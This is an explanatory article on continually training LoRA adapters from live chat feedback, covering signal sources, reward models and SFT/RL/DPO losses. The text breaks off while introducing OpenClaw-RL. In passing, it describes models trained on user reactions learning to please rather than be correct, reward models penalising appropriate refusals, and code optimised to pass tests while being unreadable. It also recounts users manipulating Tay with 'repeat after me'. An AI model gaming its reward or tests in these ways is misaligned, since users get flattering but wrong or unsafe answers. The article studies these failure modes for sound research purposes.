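# Training LoRA adapters on live user chats with imitation and reward signals: how it is done and how it goes wrong

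## What it means to keep training a chat model after release

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer people in conversation. It is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into a reply. Developers normally stop changing these weights once they release the model, so a user who complains about a bad answer in March can expect the same kind of answer in June. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) call this the prevailing approach and object that it discards everything that happens once people start using the model.

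The alternative is to keep training the model. One way that takes little compute is to freeze the released network, called the base model, and train only a LoRA adapter, a much smaller set of weights added to it. The developer updates the adapter repeatedly as conversations with users come in, combining imitation of replies that went well with a reward inferred from how users react.

### Once round the loop

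Deployment data is what the server logs when people use a released chat model. It includes the user's prompt, the model's reply, the user's follow-up message, and any thumbs-down click, edit or tool result that came with them. For example, a user might ask for a cover letter cut to half a page, get back one that is only slightly shorter, and write, "That's still a full page."

Next, a judge rates the reply. The judge can be another language model, the same model under a different prompt, a fixed rule, or a check on some outcome, such as whether the code ran. In this case the complaint counts against the reply, and a training step shifts the adapter's weights so that similar replies become less likely after similar prompts. If the user had written "perfect, thanks", the judge might have accepted the reply as an example to imitate, and the training step would have made it more likely. The next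 person who asks for a shorter letter gets an answer from the base model plus the new adapter. The server logs that answer too, and the cycle repeats.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ALCHEMIST*, describe how to engineer such systems, which they call online continual learning. The model trains on small batches of feedback, each collected after the previous update. The slower, offline approach gathers data for weeks or months, then trains once on all of it. They argue for faster updates because tastes change and facts go out of date, as with coding styles, programming interfaces and regulations. But each update changes the replies users see, which changes the reactions used for the next update, so a mistake in one round can return as training data in the next.

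### The adapter

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Take one of the network's big weight matrices, W₀. Ordinary fine-tuning would change every number in it. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the correction. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model until training begins.

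A matrix of 4096 by 4096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers and A has the same, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the original count. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output sizes. The smaller size limits what training can change, because a rank-8 correction can shift the matrix's output along at most eight directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model seldom needs more, and on their tasks a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on most of their tests, so even a small adapter can do harm, since it can change behaviour about as much as retraining the whole network would.

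LoRA makes frequent updates easier mostly by saving memory. The usual training algorithm keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, and with LoRA it keeps them only for the adapter's weights. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file they had to save after training from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer who publishes a new version every few hours only has to send out the smaller file. Training GPT-3 with LoRA was only 25% faster, since every example still has to pass through the full frozen network. Huang and colleagues found that 30% to 43% of training time can be spent repeating calculations that the server already did when it answered the user, and their system saves and reuses those results.

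Because adapter files are small, a provider can also keep a separate adapter for each customer. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take about 35 terabytes as full copies, but about 354 gigabytes as one base model with a hundred adapters. To switch customers, the server subtracts one correction from the weights and adds another. It can also keep the corrections separate from W₀ and pick one for each request, which is slower but lets it answer users with different adapters in the same batch.

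### Imitation, reward models and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. The developer supplies a prompt x and a reply y, and the training step raises the probability that the model would write that reply, token by token. It minimises −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is small when the model assigns high probability to each token of the reply. SFT has no way to mark a reply as bad, so it trains the model to imitate everything in the supplied replies, including a wrong date in an otherwise excellent answer.

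A reward model is a neural network that scores replies by predicting what people would think of them. To train it, a developer collects human judgments of replies (whether a reply is good or bad, or which of two is better) and teaches the network to predict them. It can then score millions of replies that no person has read. Its predictions can be wrong, especially for replies unlike those the raters saw.

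Reinforcement learning (RL) learns from scores, so it doesn't need an example answer to copy. The policy is the base model plus its current adapter, seen as a rule for choosing replies. It generates a reply, and the judge scores it. The update makes the reply more likely if the score is higher than the policy usually gets on such prompts, and less likely if it is lower. The aim is the highest average score over the policy's own replies. Replies generated by the same version of the model that is now in training are called on-policy data. Chat logs soon stop being on-policy, because after an update, last week's replies come from an older policy and the users' reactions to them are about a model that has since been replaced.

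### Stored memory and longer context

When a chatbot greets someone by name or remembers an allergy, its weights usually haven't changed, though people tend to say it has learned. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a public chatbot built at Meta that kept its memories as text. After a user mentioned a black cat, the system could save a line such as "I have a black cat", then look it up later and paste it into the model's input. Users could read these saved lines. An operator can delete a line like that, but if the same fact were trained into an adapter, no single number would represent it.

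Context is the text a model has available when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. A longer context lets the model take more into account, but only while the text remains there. Dong and colleagues tested learning through context and then learning through changes to the weights, using simple text games instead of chats. Their model first wrote notes on its past games and kept them in its context. It won more often as the notes accumulated, until the gains levelled off and the notes took up much of the available space. The researchers then trained the model to play without the notes as it would have played with them. It kept the improvement and went beyond what the notes alone had achieved. Because the improvement was now in the weights, it would affect every later game, even where that was unwanted.

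### Whose adapter is it?

Huang and colleagues mention that feedback can tune a model to individual or collective preferences. In practice, the developer has to choose how many people share an adapter, and a bad update affects the people who share it.

With one shared adapter, everyone's chats train it and everyone gets the result. Data is plentiful and any one user's odd tastes tend to wash out, but a lesson from one person's conversation can surface in a stranger's. An adapter for each user confines the damage to the person whose chats caused it, and lets the model suit that person closely. It also learns from very little data, and no other users are there to outvote a bad habit. Storage is no great obstacle: a million adapters of 35 megabytes come to 35 terabytes, the same as those hundred full copies of GPT-3. (An adapter for each business customer falls in between, since it is shared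 within the firm and closed to everyone outside.)

An adapter can also last for a single session. The server initializes a new adapter when the chat begins, trains it during the conversation, and deletes it at the end. Deletion keeps bad updates out of later chats but also discards good ones, so a developer might reasonably ask what the training adds over keeping the conversation in context.

### A short history, 2016 to 2023

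The most commonly cited case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it down after about 16 hours. The evidence that Tay learned this behavior from its users, as is usually claimed, is weaker than the story's fame suggests.

Microsoft described Tay as learning from its chats. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, quotes the company's pitch, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and its statement the day after launch, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, Tay picked up the abuse and began to produce it unprompted. But the same article traces many of the worst posts to a game in which a user typed "repeat after me" and Tay repeated the user's words.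 flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a blog post by a writer who went through tens of thousands of the tweets, attributes almost all the offensive ones to users dictating them. It cites Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, who attributed the feature to an old library of hand-written chatbot rules.

Dictation does not explain everything Tay said. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* records that Tay, asked whether the Holocaust happened, answered "It was made up". That answer could have come from the public data Microsoft used in building Tay. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a company spokesperson said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which could mean either that Tay copied users or that it learned from them. The copying is well documented, while the claim that Tay learned in some sense rests on Microsoft's word. It has not been established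 whether users' messages changed any weights in those 16 hours. Tay is therefore much better evidence of how fast strangers will attack a public bot than of what training on chats does.

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a loop of this kind in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, with crowdworkers standing in for users. LoRA did not exist yet, so they trained whole networks, which were tiny and picked replies from a fixed list. A classifier estimated from each message whether the user was satisfied. If so, the user's own message became an example to imitate. This makes sense in small talk, where both sides are doing the same job, but little sense for an assistant, because people asking for help aren't demonstrating how to give it. If the user seemed annoyed, the bot asked what it should have said and was trained on the answer. The bot was tested on picking the right next message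 out of 20. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.7% with a starting set of 20,000 human examples, and from 44.7% to 46.3% with the full 131,000.

In an appendix, the researchers also report training the bot on its own replies, which lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 39.0%. Keeping only replies with a favourable satisfaction score raised it only to 40.4%, so filtering by that score did not make the replies good training data. This result bears more directly on today's systems, because the accepted examples in a modern loop are also the model's own replies after a judge has passed them. Today's models write far better replies than that bot could pick, so the loss may be a different size for them.

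Meta released BlenderBot 3 publicly in August 2022 for adults in the United States, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each message. The report's title describes an agent that "continually learns", but according to a footnote to the title, training would happen in large successive batches and "the model is not updated online".

The retrained version came a year later, described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). The team had more than 353,000 conversations, and a classifier labeled about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic. Crowdworkers checked samples and rated as good 53% of the replies that users had flagged as nonsensical. The team trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' labels and the users' feedback, then used it to encourage good replies and discourage bad ones. Human evaluators rated 94.4% of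 the new model's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the old model.

### Live training in 2026, and what "without review" means

Some developers now update their models much more often. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains a new version of its model every five hours on billions of tokens of user interactions. Research systems such as OpenClaw-RL and MetaClaw train agents on their own live conversations.

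At that pace it becomes tempting to drop review. Review here means any check, by people or software, between a chat and its use in training, or between an updated adapter and its users. Examples include a filter that removes home addresses from the logs and a release gate, which is a set of tests that an adapter must pass before anyone gets it. The judge does not count as review because it scores how well a reply went, and a user can be delighted with a reply that is false or dangerous.

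"Without review" means that a judge scores each chat, the adapter trains on that verdict, and the updated adapter serves the next user, with no check on the data before training or on the adapter before release. Hancock and colleagues came close to this in how they handled data. They found afterwards that some workers had given poor answers or misunderstood the task, but kept those conversations because they wanted a process that needed no developer. They had no public users to release the resulting model to. Huang and colleagues, whose system would make the whole loop faster, ask whether fresh chats are safe to train on immediately and whether the updated model can go straight to users, but they refer to other people's safeguards for the answers.

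## Turning users' reactions into training signals

Before an adapter can learn from a chat, the developer has to decide what counts as evidence that a reply was good. The main candidates are ratings that users click, the messages they write next, actions such as keeping or reverting a code edit, and outcomes that software can check. Some of these appear in almost every chat, and others in one message out of a thousand. All of them are biased towards certain replies for reasons that have little to do with quality, and the model learns that bias in training.

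### Ratings

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down arrives within seconds and needs little interpretation, but users rarely click. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's developers. Their random sample of 372 developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 replies, or 0.6%. Heart reactions on Meta's AI chatbot are even rarer, at about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*).

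Users who rate answers are also an unrepresentative sample. Zhao, Patterson and colleagues report in *From Metrics to Meaning* that users of an Amazon chatbot rated 212 of 6,616 answers in one month, with 181 thumbs down and 31 up. After the team updated the model, the ratings suggested that users preferred the new version. The team then used automatic scores of answer quality to estimate satisfaction across a much larger set of questions, most of them unrated, and this estimate fell. The estimate could be wrong too, because the team fitted it to the same voluntary ratings. Still, training on the raw ratings could have made the model worse.

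Ratings favour some topics and tones over others. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, often as a friendly goodbye. They trained a reward model on a million messages and labelled every message without a heart as a negative example, so a correct answer about tax that drew no reaction got the same label as a wrong one. The model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, and the researchers say it mainly captures positive tone.

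### Written follow-ups

A user's next message often shows what they thought of the last reply. They may say thanks, point out a mistake, explain how to fix it, or rephrase the question. These reactions usually come within minutes, and nobody has to request them. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used cues such as the length of the user's response because ordinary users may never rate anything.

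Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of developers' messages in Cider Chat. About 7% were negative and 1% positive, which is roughly 13 times as much feedback as developers gave through the thumbs buttons. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) similarly classified 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users shared their logs in exchange for free access to GPT models. Of these, 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neither. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found feedback in 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations from the same collection, with more than three messages expressing dissatisfaction for every one expressing satisfaction.

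Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found a much higher figure. They labelled 109 conversations by hand, some from WildChat and some from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website for comparing chatbots. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the datasets define feedback. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request, or a request for something the reply left out, as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues told their classifier to answer "neutral" unless the evidence was strong, and they treat a related follow-up question as mild approval because it suggests the user is engaged. So a message like "What about step three?" could count as negative feedback in one dataset and mild approval in the other.

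Silence is even harder to interpret, because users may move on when they are satisfied or when they have given up. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) mentions the first possibility, but its method relies on explicit cues such as "that's wrong". About a third of the Cider Chat conversations contained only one message from the developer, so they had no follow-up to interpret.

People can't read millions of follow-up messages, so a language model usually labels them, with uneven accuracy. Nam and colleagues' labels matched human ones 75% of the time, and only 69% of the time for positive messages. Their model also mislabelled pasted error logs as user anger until they started removing the logs. Shi and colleagues measured agreement between GPT-4 and people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.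 Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a harder task, labelling every user message in a whole conversation. It found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

People don't always agree with each other either. In Liu and colleagues' work, two annotators sorted messages into positive, negative and no feedback with a kappa of 0.74. But Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about a large study of ChatGPT's users, reports a kappa of only 0.13 between people who judged whether an interaction had gone well.

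### Actions and checked outcomes

Users' actions avoid some of these problems. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, points out that politeness doesn't distort them, since a shopper who politely gives up still hasn't bought anything. Every interaction also leaves some action to record, even if the user never comments.

Some user actions come much later than others. A developer accepts or rejects a code suggestion in seconds, while a shopper might return a product weeks after buying it. By then, a system that updates every few hours has replaced the adapter many times. Nam and colleagues consider the acceptance rate a useful signal for autocomplete, where each suggestion is either taken or not, but in a chat there is often nothing to accept.

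Whether users return is an even slower signal. Han and colleagues counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. Users who had given more hearts on day one were somewhat more likely to return, but the team warns that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. A user who leaves has usually seen dozens of replies, and the logs don't record which one drove them away.

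Users' actions are also biased signals. A developer may keep an edit because the bug in it hasn't surfaced yet, or revert a good one because the plan changed. People can also choose only from what they are offered, so a purchase may mean the product was the best of a poor selection.

A verified outcome is a direct check on whether the task got done, such as whether the tests pass or the refund appears in the database. Where such a check exists, it covers every attempt, often within seconds, and a polite reply doesn't affect the result. But somebody has to write the check, and most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a cover letter or advice about a quarrel, can't be tested this way. A model trained only on verified outcomes would mostly learn about code and transactions. It would also learn only what the checks measure, so it could write programs that pass all their tests but are unreadable.

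### Does training on complaints help?

Most of the readable feedback is negative, so several groups have tried to learn from complaints. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what an unhappy user had wanted, such as shorter answers, and then write a better reply based on that summary. They also told it to keep the reply safe. They paired each new reply with the one that had drawn the complaint, which gave them 20,281 pairs. They then trained three small open models, first with SFT on the better replies and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

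After training on the user data, Microsoft's Phi 3 raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares replies, from 24.3% to 34.9%. The researchers also trained a control model on ordinary prompts without user complaints, again using replies written by GPT-4, and it reached 32.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating GPT-4. For Qwen 2, another of the three models, the control scored slightly higher than the version trained on user data, at 40.6% against 39.4%.

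The most relevant result for a live loop comes from the setup where each model wrote its own training replies, because such a loop has no stronger model to copy. In that setup, Qwen 2 reached 42.6% with the user data, compared with 38.3% for the control. GPT-4 still summarised the complaints and removed pairs that didn't fit them.

Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, sometimes using the complaint and sometimes using only the original request, and then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, using the complaint helped one of the models, Vicuna, on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. Vicuna's score rose from 6.09 to 6.86 with the complaint and to 6.38 without it. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, rewrites that used the complaint lowered Vicuna's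 score from 26.0 to 23.4, while rewrites from the request alone raised it to 28.0.

They also tested KTO, a training method that needs only a good-or-bad verdict on each reply. It trained the models towards replies that users had praised and away from those they had complained about, much as a live loop would. Regardless of which collection of chats was used, Vicuna barely improved on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench. The other model, Mistral, started from much lower scores and improved.

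One proposed explanation is that complaints often reveal a wish that the original request never stated. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely, and WildBench has many of those. The problem with praise was that the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a chatbot for breaking its rules.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is better than such results suggest, and that automatic judges miss its value. They had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback, then had another model check whether the revision fixed the problem. One experiment used faults they had planted themselves, such as swapped cause and effect, with simulated feedback to match. The other used 1,000 cases from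 real conversations.

| Replies to revise | Model making the revision | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

They then picked out the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which of the two revisions was better. For real conversations, it chose the fixed one 34% of the time when Gemini had written the revisions and 54% when Qwen had. Shi and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 didn't reliably prefer replies written to suit a user until they showed it what that user wanted. Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic judges, so they may have missed some of the benefit.

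The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it appears in the table. The test measured whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favors revisions written with the complaint in view. The model that judged the revisions also agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors). Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps to repair the reply it is about, but they did not train a model, so their work leaves open whether training on thousands of complaints gives the next user better answers.

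Their experiments suggest that a model tends to be a worse judge of mistakes it can't correct alone. When Gemini compared pairs of Qwen's revisions, it picked the correct one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. This is a problem for anyone who plans to use the model as its own judge, because users have the most to teach it about the mistakes it can't fix alone.

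Much real feedback also applies only to the person who gave it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe may then mention being vegan, but that doesn't mean the model should give everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such feedback, which left only 47.9% of the total. An adapter shared by many users needs this filter, but an adapter for a single user could also learn from the vegan remark.

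### A reward model trained on real chats

Peng and colleagues used the feedback in WildChat to train a reward model. They sorted reactions into four levels, from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, and dropped the unclear ones. That left about 186,000 examples. For each reply, their network estimates the probability that the user's reaction y would be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reward is

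R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, for instance, the reply scores 2.7, which is the average level the network expects.

On RewardBench, a standard test, the larger version of this model scored below seven of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison. But it beat all eight on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the correct answer when the wrong one has the more appealing style. The researchers suggest that the model learned not to score answers higher for being long, because users in real chats tend to complain about answers that are long and wrong.

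They then used the smaller version to show how much damage a few bad labels can do. Users often react angrily when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the team had found and corrected 572 labels that such reactions had made wrong, about 0.3% of the data. In test cases where refusing was right, the reward model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, the corrections lowered the share of cases where it scored a helpful answer above a refusal from 97.0% to 72.0%.

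The 572 labels suggest that a developer can't ignore refusals, even though Liu and colleagues found that they made up less than 3% of replies in the chats they sampled. Finding those labels took a deliberate check of the data, which a loop without review doesn't include.

Peng and colleagues also compared training sets of the same size drawn from different numbers of users. The reward model was consistently better when the data came from ten times as many users. This is a reason to learn from everyone's chats, even for a developer who wants to give each user a separate adapter.

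### How many thanked replies are failures?

Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of the tasks people give it. Users thank it after 60% of its successes and 20% of its failures, in the latter case because they are being polite or haven't noticed the problem. Out of 100 tasks, users thank the model for 18 successes and 14 failures. If the judge accepts every thanked reply as an example to imitate, 44% of the accepted examples are failures.

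On a harder task, where the model succeeds 10% of the time, the same users would thank it for 6 successes and 18 failures, so 75% of the accepted examples would be failures.

| Success rate | Thanked successes per 100 tasks | Thanked failures per 100 tasks | Failures among thanked replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| 50% | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| 30% | 18 | 14 | 44% |
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 75% |

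In general, if the model succeeds on a share s of tasks, and users thank it after a share t of successes and a share f of failures, then

failures among thanked replies = (1 − s)f / (st + (1 − s)f)

As the task gets harder, failures make up a larger share of the examples the judge accepts, even if the judge and the users behave as before, because there are more failures for users to thank politely. At a 10% success rate, users would have to thank successes 81 times as often as failures to keep failures down to 10% of the accepted examples. Here they thank successes three times as often. Real users may well do worse than this on hard tasks, because errors are harder to spot, which raises f.

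Complaints, unlike thanks, become less reliable as the success rate rises. If users complain about half of all failures and 5% of successes, about 1% of complaints are about good replies at a 10% success rate, compared with 47% at a 90% success rate. Complaints are therefore the more reliable signal on hard tasks, and thanks on easy ones. But SFT can only imitate, so it can't use a complaint unless someone writes a better reply. Otherwise, it has to rely on thanks, even on hard tasks, where they are less reliable.

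### Misread users and mistaken users

The 20% of failures that earn thanks can come from two errors. In one, the judge misreads the user. Kongsilp trained adapters on the reactions of simulated users, and in one experiment the judge took "thank you so much for trying" as approval when the shopper was giving up. Sarcasm causes the same problem. A better or stricter judge can reduce these mistakes.

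In the other error, the judge reads the user's reaction correctly, but the user is wrong. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be happy with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect. This happens most when the user can't see the result. In a simulated customer-service test, Kongsilp found that 20 of 34 approvals followed failed tasks, because the customers couldn't see the database that should have changed. Their thanks were sincere, and no judge could have detected the failures from their messages, because the customers didn't know about them.

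A developer can find out which error is occurring by sampling accepted examples, checking what happened, and rereading what the users wrote. If the messages look doubtful in hindsight, the step that interprets them needs improvement. If they look sincere, the developer needs other evidence, such as a check on the outcome or a later action like a cancelled booking.

### What it costs to skip unclear reactions

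The obvious defence against misreading users' reactions is to learn only from clear ones. Suppose a stricter judge accepts 30% of successes and 2% of failures, instead of 60% and 20%. On the hard task with a 10% success rate, failures drop from 75% to about 38% of accepted examples, but the number of accepted examples per 100 tasks also drops, from 24 to about 5.

Studies with real or simulated users show the same trade-off. Peng and colleagues found that their reward model's accuracy rose from less than 80% to 87% when they kept only the comparisons where it gave the two replies clearly different scores, which meant discarding about half of them. When Kongsilp made the feedback reader stricter, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised only 59% of the users who had accepted the result, down from 70%.

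Discarding reactions also biases the sample. A strict judge keeps effusive reactions, such as "Perfect!!", and furious ones, but drops users who read a good answer and quietly get on with their work. The model then learns mainly from the preferences of users who react strongly.

A service with millions of users can discard most of its data and still have enough for training, but doing the same for one person's adapter would leave too little. The developers in Nam and colleagues' sample sent an average of 97 messages each over the nine weeks. At the rates in that study, a typical developer would have written about seven recognisably negative messages and one recognisably positive one, so an adapter trained only on that developer's chats would have had a single approved reply to imitate.

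## Combining imitation and reward in one adapter update

Learning from complaints as well as thanks requires a loss that can lower a reply's probability. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and its gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight. The developer can add several losses together and compute one adapter update from the sum.

### The terms of the loss

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives reply y to prompt x. Its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, so the SFT loss on an accepted example is

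L_SFT = −log π(y | x)

For any scored reply, accepted or not, the policy-gradient loss is

L_PG = −A log π(y | x)

Here A is the advantage, the reply's score minus the policy's average score on such prompts. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the policy succeeds 60% of the time, a success has an advantage of 0.4 and a failure has an advantage of −0.6.

The imitation and reward losses are identical if A is 1 for accepted replies and 0 for all others. Training a model to imitate its own accepted replies is therefore a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which no reply gets a negative score.

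With negative advantages, training could keep reducing the loss by making a bad reply ever less likely, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. This could damage good replies that share the bad reply's wording. The usual remedy is clipping, in which the trainer compares each token's current probability with its probability under the policy that generated the reply, and stops pushing the ratio further once it leaves a set range. With limits of 0.8 and 1.28, the trainer stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad reply once it has fallen by 20%, and stops raising the probability of a token in a good reply once it has risen by 28%. These limits apply to one round of training, and the next round measures changes from the new policy.

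If the developer has two replies to the same prompt, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, a preference loss can use both. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) gives the DPO loss for such a pair, which in this notation is

L_DPO = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))])

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reference model π_ref stays fixed during training and is usually the model that training started from. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the better reply's probability while halving the worse one's, the loss falls to 0.63. It would also fall to 0.63 if the better reply's probability halved and the worse one's dropped to an eighth, because the loss depends only on the better reply's ratio divided by the worse one's. Adding the SFT loss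 on the better reply discourages training from lowering that reply's probability.

The last term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

It is zero when the two models agree. The trainer estimates it from replies that the policy wrote, because there are too many possible replies to sum over.

DPO contains this penalty already. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the goal of maximising the average reward r minus β times the KL penalty, and derives the policy that does this best:

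π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to 1. Solving for the reward expresses it in terms of Z(x) and the two models' probabilities. DPO puts that expression into a standard model of choice, in which the chance that someone prefers one reply to another is σ of the difference in their rewards. Z(x) cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore describes the KL constraint as implicit in the reference model.

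The whole loss is the weighted sum

L = w₁L_SFT + w₂L_PG + w₃L_DPO + β KL(π‖π_ref)

A developer can leave terms out by setting their weights to zero. Kongsilp's nightly updates, for example, use SFT and DPO.

The weights are harder to choose than they look in the formula. Suppose a batch has 100 scored replies, and the judge accepted five of them as examples. Averaging the SFT loss over those five gives each one 20 times the influence it would have in an average over all 100. A reply that appears in both of the first two terms also gets a total weight of w₁ + w₂A, so with equal weights, the two terms cancel for an accepted reply with an advantage of −1. This could happen when a user thanks the model for code that then fails its tests.

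### Only A and B change

For one weight matrix W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, let G be the gradient of the total loss with respect to W. Ordinary fine-tuning would subtract a small multiple of G from W. With an adapter, the chain rule gives

gradient for B = (α/r)GAᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r)BᵀG

As in the original method of Hu and colleagues, the trainer applies only these two gradients, whatever mixture of losses produced G. On the first step B is zero, so A's gradient is also zero and only B changes.

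The adapter also removes the need to store a separate reference model. The KL penalty and DPO both use the reference model's probabilities, and ordinary fine-tuning has to keep a second copy of the model in memory to compute them. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, that copy takes 16 gigabytes. With an adapter, the trainer skips the BA part and uses the network already in memory as the base model. This requires an extra pass through the network.

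### One number per reply or one per token

Suppose a 300-token program is correct except for one line, which imports a library the user can't install. A reward of −1 lowers the probability of all 300 tokens, including the correct ones. The correct tokens also appear in programs that succeed, so these errors average out over many chats, but one user may not supply that many. SFT on a corrected program is much more precise, because it raises the probability of the right library at the point where the program imports it. It lowers the old library's probability only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must sum to 1.

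Imitation's precision depends on having a better text to imitate. Training a model to imitate its own accepted reply reinforces every token equally, as a reward of +1 would. Reward also covers more chats, because a judge can score most replies that have a follow-up, including those that drew complaints.

Imitation can also come first, as a separate stage. *UserRL* (2025), a study of agents trained with simulated users, found that starting with SFT was essential for later gains from RL. RL can only reinforce replies that the policy sometimes produces, but SFT can teach it new ones.

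In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and DPO on WildChat conversations. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite replies that users had asked to change, then trained it with DPO on pairs of old and new replies and, separately, with SFT on the new replies alone. In a second experiment, the model wrote 64 replies to each prompt, and a reward model that was also given a summary of the user's preferences picked the best and worst. DPO beat SFT in both experiments, which they attribute to SFT learning only from good examples.

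Training on rewrites that ignored the users' complaints still gave much of the benefit. OpenAI's o3 compared the trained models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's tastes into account. Llama's replies won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 52.0% after DPO on rewrites that used the complaint, and 46.3% after DPO on rewrites that ignored it. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the two kinds of rewrite led to almost the same score, 35.2% and 34.7%.

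The gains also depended on a filter that dropped rewrites a reward model scored below the original, along with pairs that probably came from unclear prompts. Without it, the improvement shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5 in the test based on users' tastes, and from 17.7 to 3.3 on standard benchmarks. One possible reason is that the team kept the users' follow-up messages but replaced the ChatGPT replies before them with new ones from Llama, so some complaints were about faults that only ChatGPT's reply had. The experiments used a fixed set of old chats, and Jin and colleagues mention no adapter, so they presumably trained all the weights.

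### OpenClaw-RL, step by step

Gen-Verse's *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) is open-source software that trains a personal AI agent while its owner uses it. The agent, OpenClaw, runs on the user's computer and sends its requests to a server that hosts the model. After each reply, the server waits for the next event, such as a user message or tool output.

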